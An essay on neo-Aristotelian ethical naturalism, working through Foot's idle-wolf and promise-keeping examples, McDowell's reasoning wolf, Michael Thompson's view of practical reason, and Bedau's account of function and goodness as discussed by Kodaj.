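Foot counts a wolf as defective if it eats what the pack kills but takes no part in the hunt, even if it is strong and well fed, because wolves live by hunting together. Levy (2009) compares it to a honeybee that does not dance to show the others where food is, and notes that neither animal necessarily suffers from its own defect. A slow deer still counts as defective even on a day when a faster one happens to run into a trap.

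Foot thought human vice has the same structure. One of her examples, taken from Elizabeth Anscombe, is promise-keeping. People need others to do things for them, but nobody can get a letter written by pushing someone else's hand across the paper, and few people have enough authority, power or charm to get all the help they need. Promises solve this problem as long as people generally keep them. So a man who breaks his word whenever it suits him may do very well, but, like the idle wolf, he has something wrong with him as a member of his species. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot* explains that a vice, on this view, is a defect in how someone responds to reasons. We can criticise him for it, as we could not for bad eyesight.

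Critics have doubted whether biology supports this picture. Eckert (2025), who defends Foot and Michael Thompson, lists an outdated concept of nature among the usual complaints. Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* reconstructs two objections that appeal to evolution. A particularly awkward possibility is that people do best by being honest in some situations and dishonest in others. Hendley quotes Chrisoula Andreou's view that, by default, "being a mixed moral type is naturally sound". If she is right, occasional cheating may be a harmless variation rather than a defect.

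Street's example of lions raises a similar worry. A male lion that spares another male's cubs might be defective by the standard for lions. Foot can reply that this standard does not apply to us. But then being a good member of one's kind is admirable only if the kind has a reasonably decent way of life, which leaves open what makes a way of life decent.

Foot was somewhat vague about what living well involves beyond survival and reproduction. Hendley cites a more specific proposal from Rosalind Hursthouse, who evaluated the more sophisticated social animals by four ends: the individual's survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group.

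### A wolf that can reason

In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires reason. Ordinary wolves hunt because they have an impulse to hunt. The reasoning wolf can step back from this impulse, notice that it might idle through the hunt and still get some of the meat, and ask why it should join in. If told that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree and still ask why it should. The logic of Michael Thompson's sentences seems to allow this, since what wolves need does not settle what this wolf has reason to do, just as "Cats have four legs" does not settle how many legs a particular cat has.

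McDowell still thinks there are reasons to be good. As Cadilha (2019) explains in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, McDowell holds that a decent upbringing gives people a "second nature" that lets them see reasons that were already there. On this view, a man who finds a wallet and sees no reason to return it has missed one, even if no argument from his present desires could persuade him. McDowell calls it a "fantasy" to look for support for such reasons outside ethics. Cadilha objects that this leaves us with no independent way to tell who sees the reasons correctly, and makes seeing them a matter of luck. Hendley thinks McDowell needs something like Foot's account of human life to reassure us that ethical reasons are real.

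Foot changed her mind about whether everyone has reason to be moral. According to Voorhoeve, she first argued that virtues such as courage and temperance benefit anyone, whatever they want. Later she thought that a person could recognise moral rules, as they might rules of etiquette, and have no reason to follow them. In *Natural Goodness* she argued that acting well and acting rationally are connected by definition. Someone who asks why he should keep a promise may want to know what is wrong with breaking it, and she could explain what promises do for human beings. If he accepts this and still asks why he should do what is good, she doubted that his "should" meant anything.

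This works only if the good that a reasoning creature aims at is the same as what is good by the standard of its species. McDowell's wolf asks, "Why should I do what creatures like me generally need?" That question does not seem empty, though "Why should I do what I have most reason to do?" may well be.

Michael Thompson answers differently, denying that Foot was trying to justify ethics from outside. On his account, practical reason is a power that some kinds of animal have, like sight, and it can take different forms in different kinds. There might be creatures that reason only about how to satisfy their appetites, and others that also consider their own future but never justice. Human beings, he thinks, characteristically act on considerations of justice for their own sake. In *Apprehending Human Form* (2007), he argues against "an exaggerated empiricism" about how we know our own form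 of life. He holds that we know it from the inside, by thinking in these ways, rather than by watching people as a zoologist watches wolves, and that our thinking in these ways is part of what makes the thoughts true.

What the wolf should do therefore depends on how wolves have come to reason. If reasoning wolves characteristically treat the pack's needs as a reason to act, a wolf that cannot recognize this reason has a defect of mind, just as a blind wolf has a defect of sight. If they reason only about how to get meat, the idle wolf has made no mistake.

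This is probably the best reply to McDowell, but it requires large concessions. If justice provides reasons partly because human beings characteristically treat it as a reason, then those reasons depend on human attitudes, though not on those of any single person. This does not seem to be realism by Street's definition. Her dilemma would then lose much of its force, since natural selection did not have to lead anyone to truths independent of human attitudes. But Nagel wanted values that hold whatever human beings are like. The reply also makes function less important, although function was supposed to provide the reason. Facts about what promises are for explain why people who keep them can live together, but Michael Thompson concedes that our confidence in justice "must, at a certain level, be groundless".

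### Goodness as a part of purpose

Foot uses functions to explain goodness, and Mark Bedau does the reverse. On Bedau's definition, as Kodaj restates it, a heart beats in order to circulate blood if it beats because (a) beating contributes to circulation and (b) circulation is good for the animal. Both (a) and (b) must help explain why the heart beats, so it is not enough that the heart beats because of (a) and that (b) also happens to be true.

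What this adds to physics depends on what goodness is. If goodness depends only on who is judging, so does purpose. If someone could define goodness in physical terms, purposes would be physical too. If neither is the case, value that can't be reduced to physics helps explain why hearts beat, which few physicalists would accept. Kodaj finds it hard to see how value could make a heart beat. Circulation keeps an animal alive, which keeps its heart beating, whether or not its survival is good.

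Kodaj also argues that goals need not be good. In one example, a man sets out, for no particular reason, to count the blades of grass in his garden. He clearly has a goal, but reaching it would be neither good nor bad. Someone might also think that human history has destruction as its goal. This may be false, but it does not seem self-contradictory, though it would be if every goal were good by definition.

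Steve is a more convincing counterexample than history, where it is unclear what would make a catastrophe the goal and not merely the result. Bedau could say that the count seems worth making to Steve, but then Steve's goal comes from his opinion and not from any real goodness. Kodaj allows that the definition may be right about biological functions, which Bedau designed it for. Even there, it matters whose good counts. A worker honeybee's barbed sting defends the hive, but she usually dies if she uses it on a mammal, so its function is not good for her.

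Bedau's and Foot's accounts are circular when combined. Foot explains what is good in an animal by what its parts and habits do in the life of its kind, while Bedau explains what those parts and habits are for by what is good. Both may be right that purpose and goodness are connected, but then neither purpose nor goodness explains the other. Kodaj similarly points out that anyone who wants to turn Bedau's definition into a physical account of purpose must first explain value without mentioning purpose.

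### From function to reason and from function to feeling

A reasoning wolf can know what hunting does for wolves and still ask why it should hunt, just as someone can know what C-fibres are for and still ask why a burnt paw should hurt. Michael Thompson treats justice much as Koons's theory treats pain, by making it part of the creature's nature. This makes an unjust person defective, but it doesn't explain why he should care about the defect.

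Functions come closer to explaining value than to explaining feeling. If a heart is for pumping, a heart that has stopped is failing, so the function brings with it a standard of good and bad. We can apparently imagine a dog that has all its functions but no feelings, but we cannot imagine one whose heart is for pumping and does not fail when it stops. However, the function does not give a creature that understands the standard a reason to care about meeting it.

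The two questions also need different kinds of answer. The wolf is deciding what to do, and reasons for acting may have to stop somewhere, so Foot could be right that at some point there is nothing left to ask. That does not help someone who wonders why a burn hurts, because he is not looking for a reason to act.

Street's solution also works much better for value than for pain. If goodness depends on what creatures care about, we can keep most of our ordinary judgements about what is good. But if a burn hurt only because the person burned judged that it did, newborn babies could not be in pain, since they can't make such judgements.

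For animals like us, however, caring about things usually involves feeling something. Freedom from pain is one of Hursthouse's four ends, and a burnt paw is bad largely because it hurts. Foot's functions can explain why an injury is a defect, but we need an explanation of experience to say why the animal also suffers from it.
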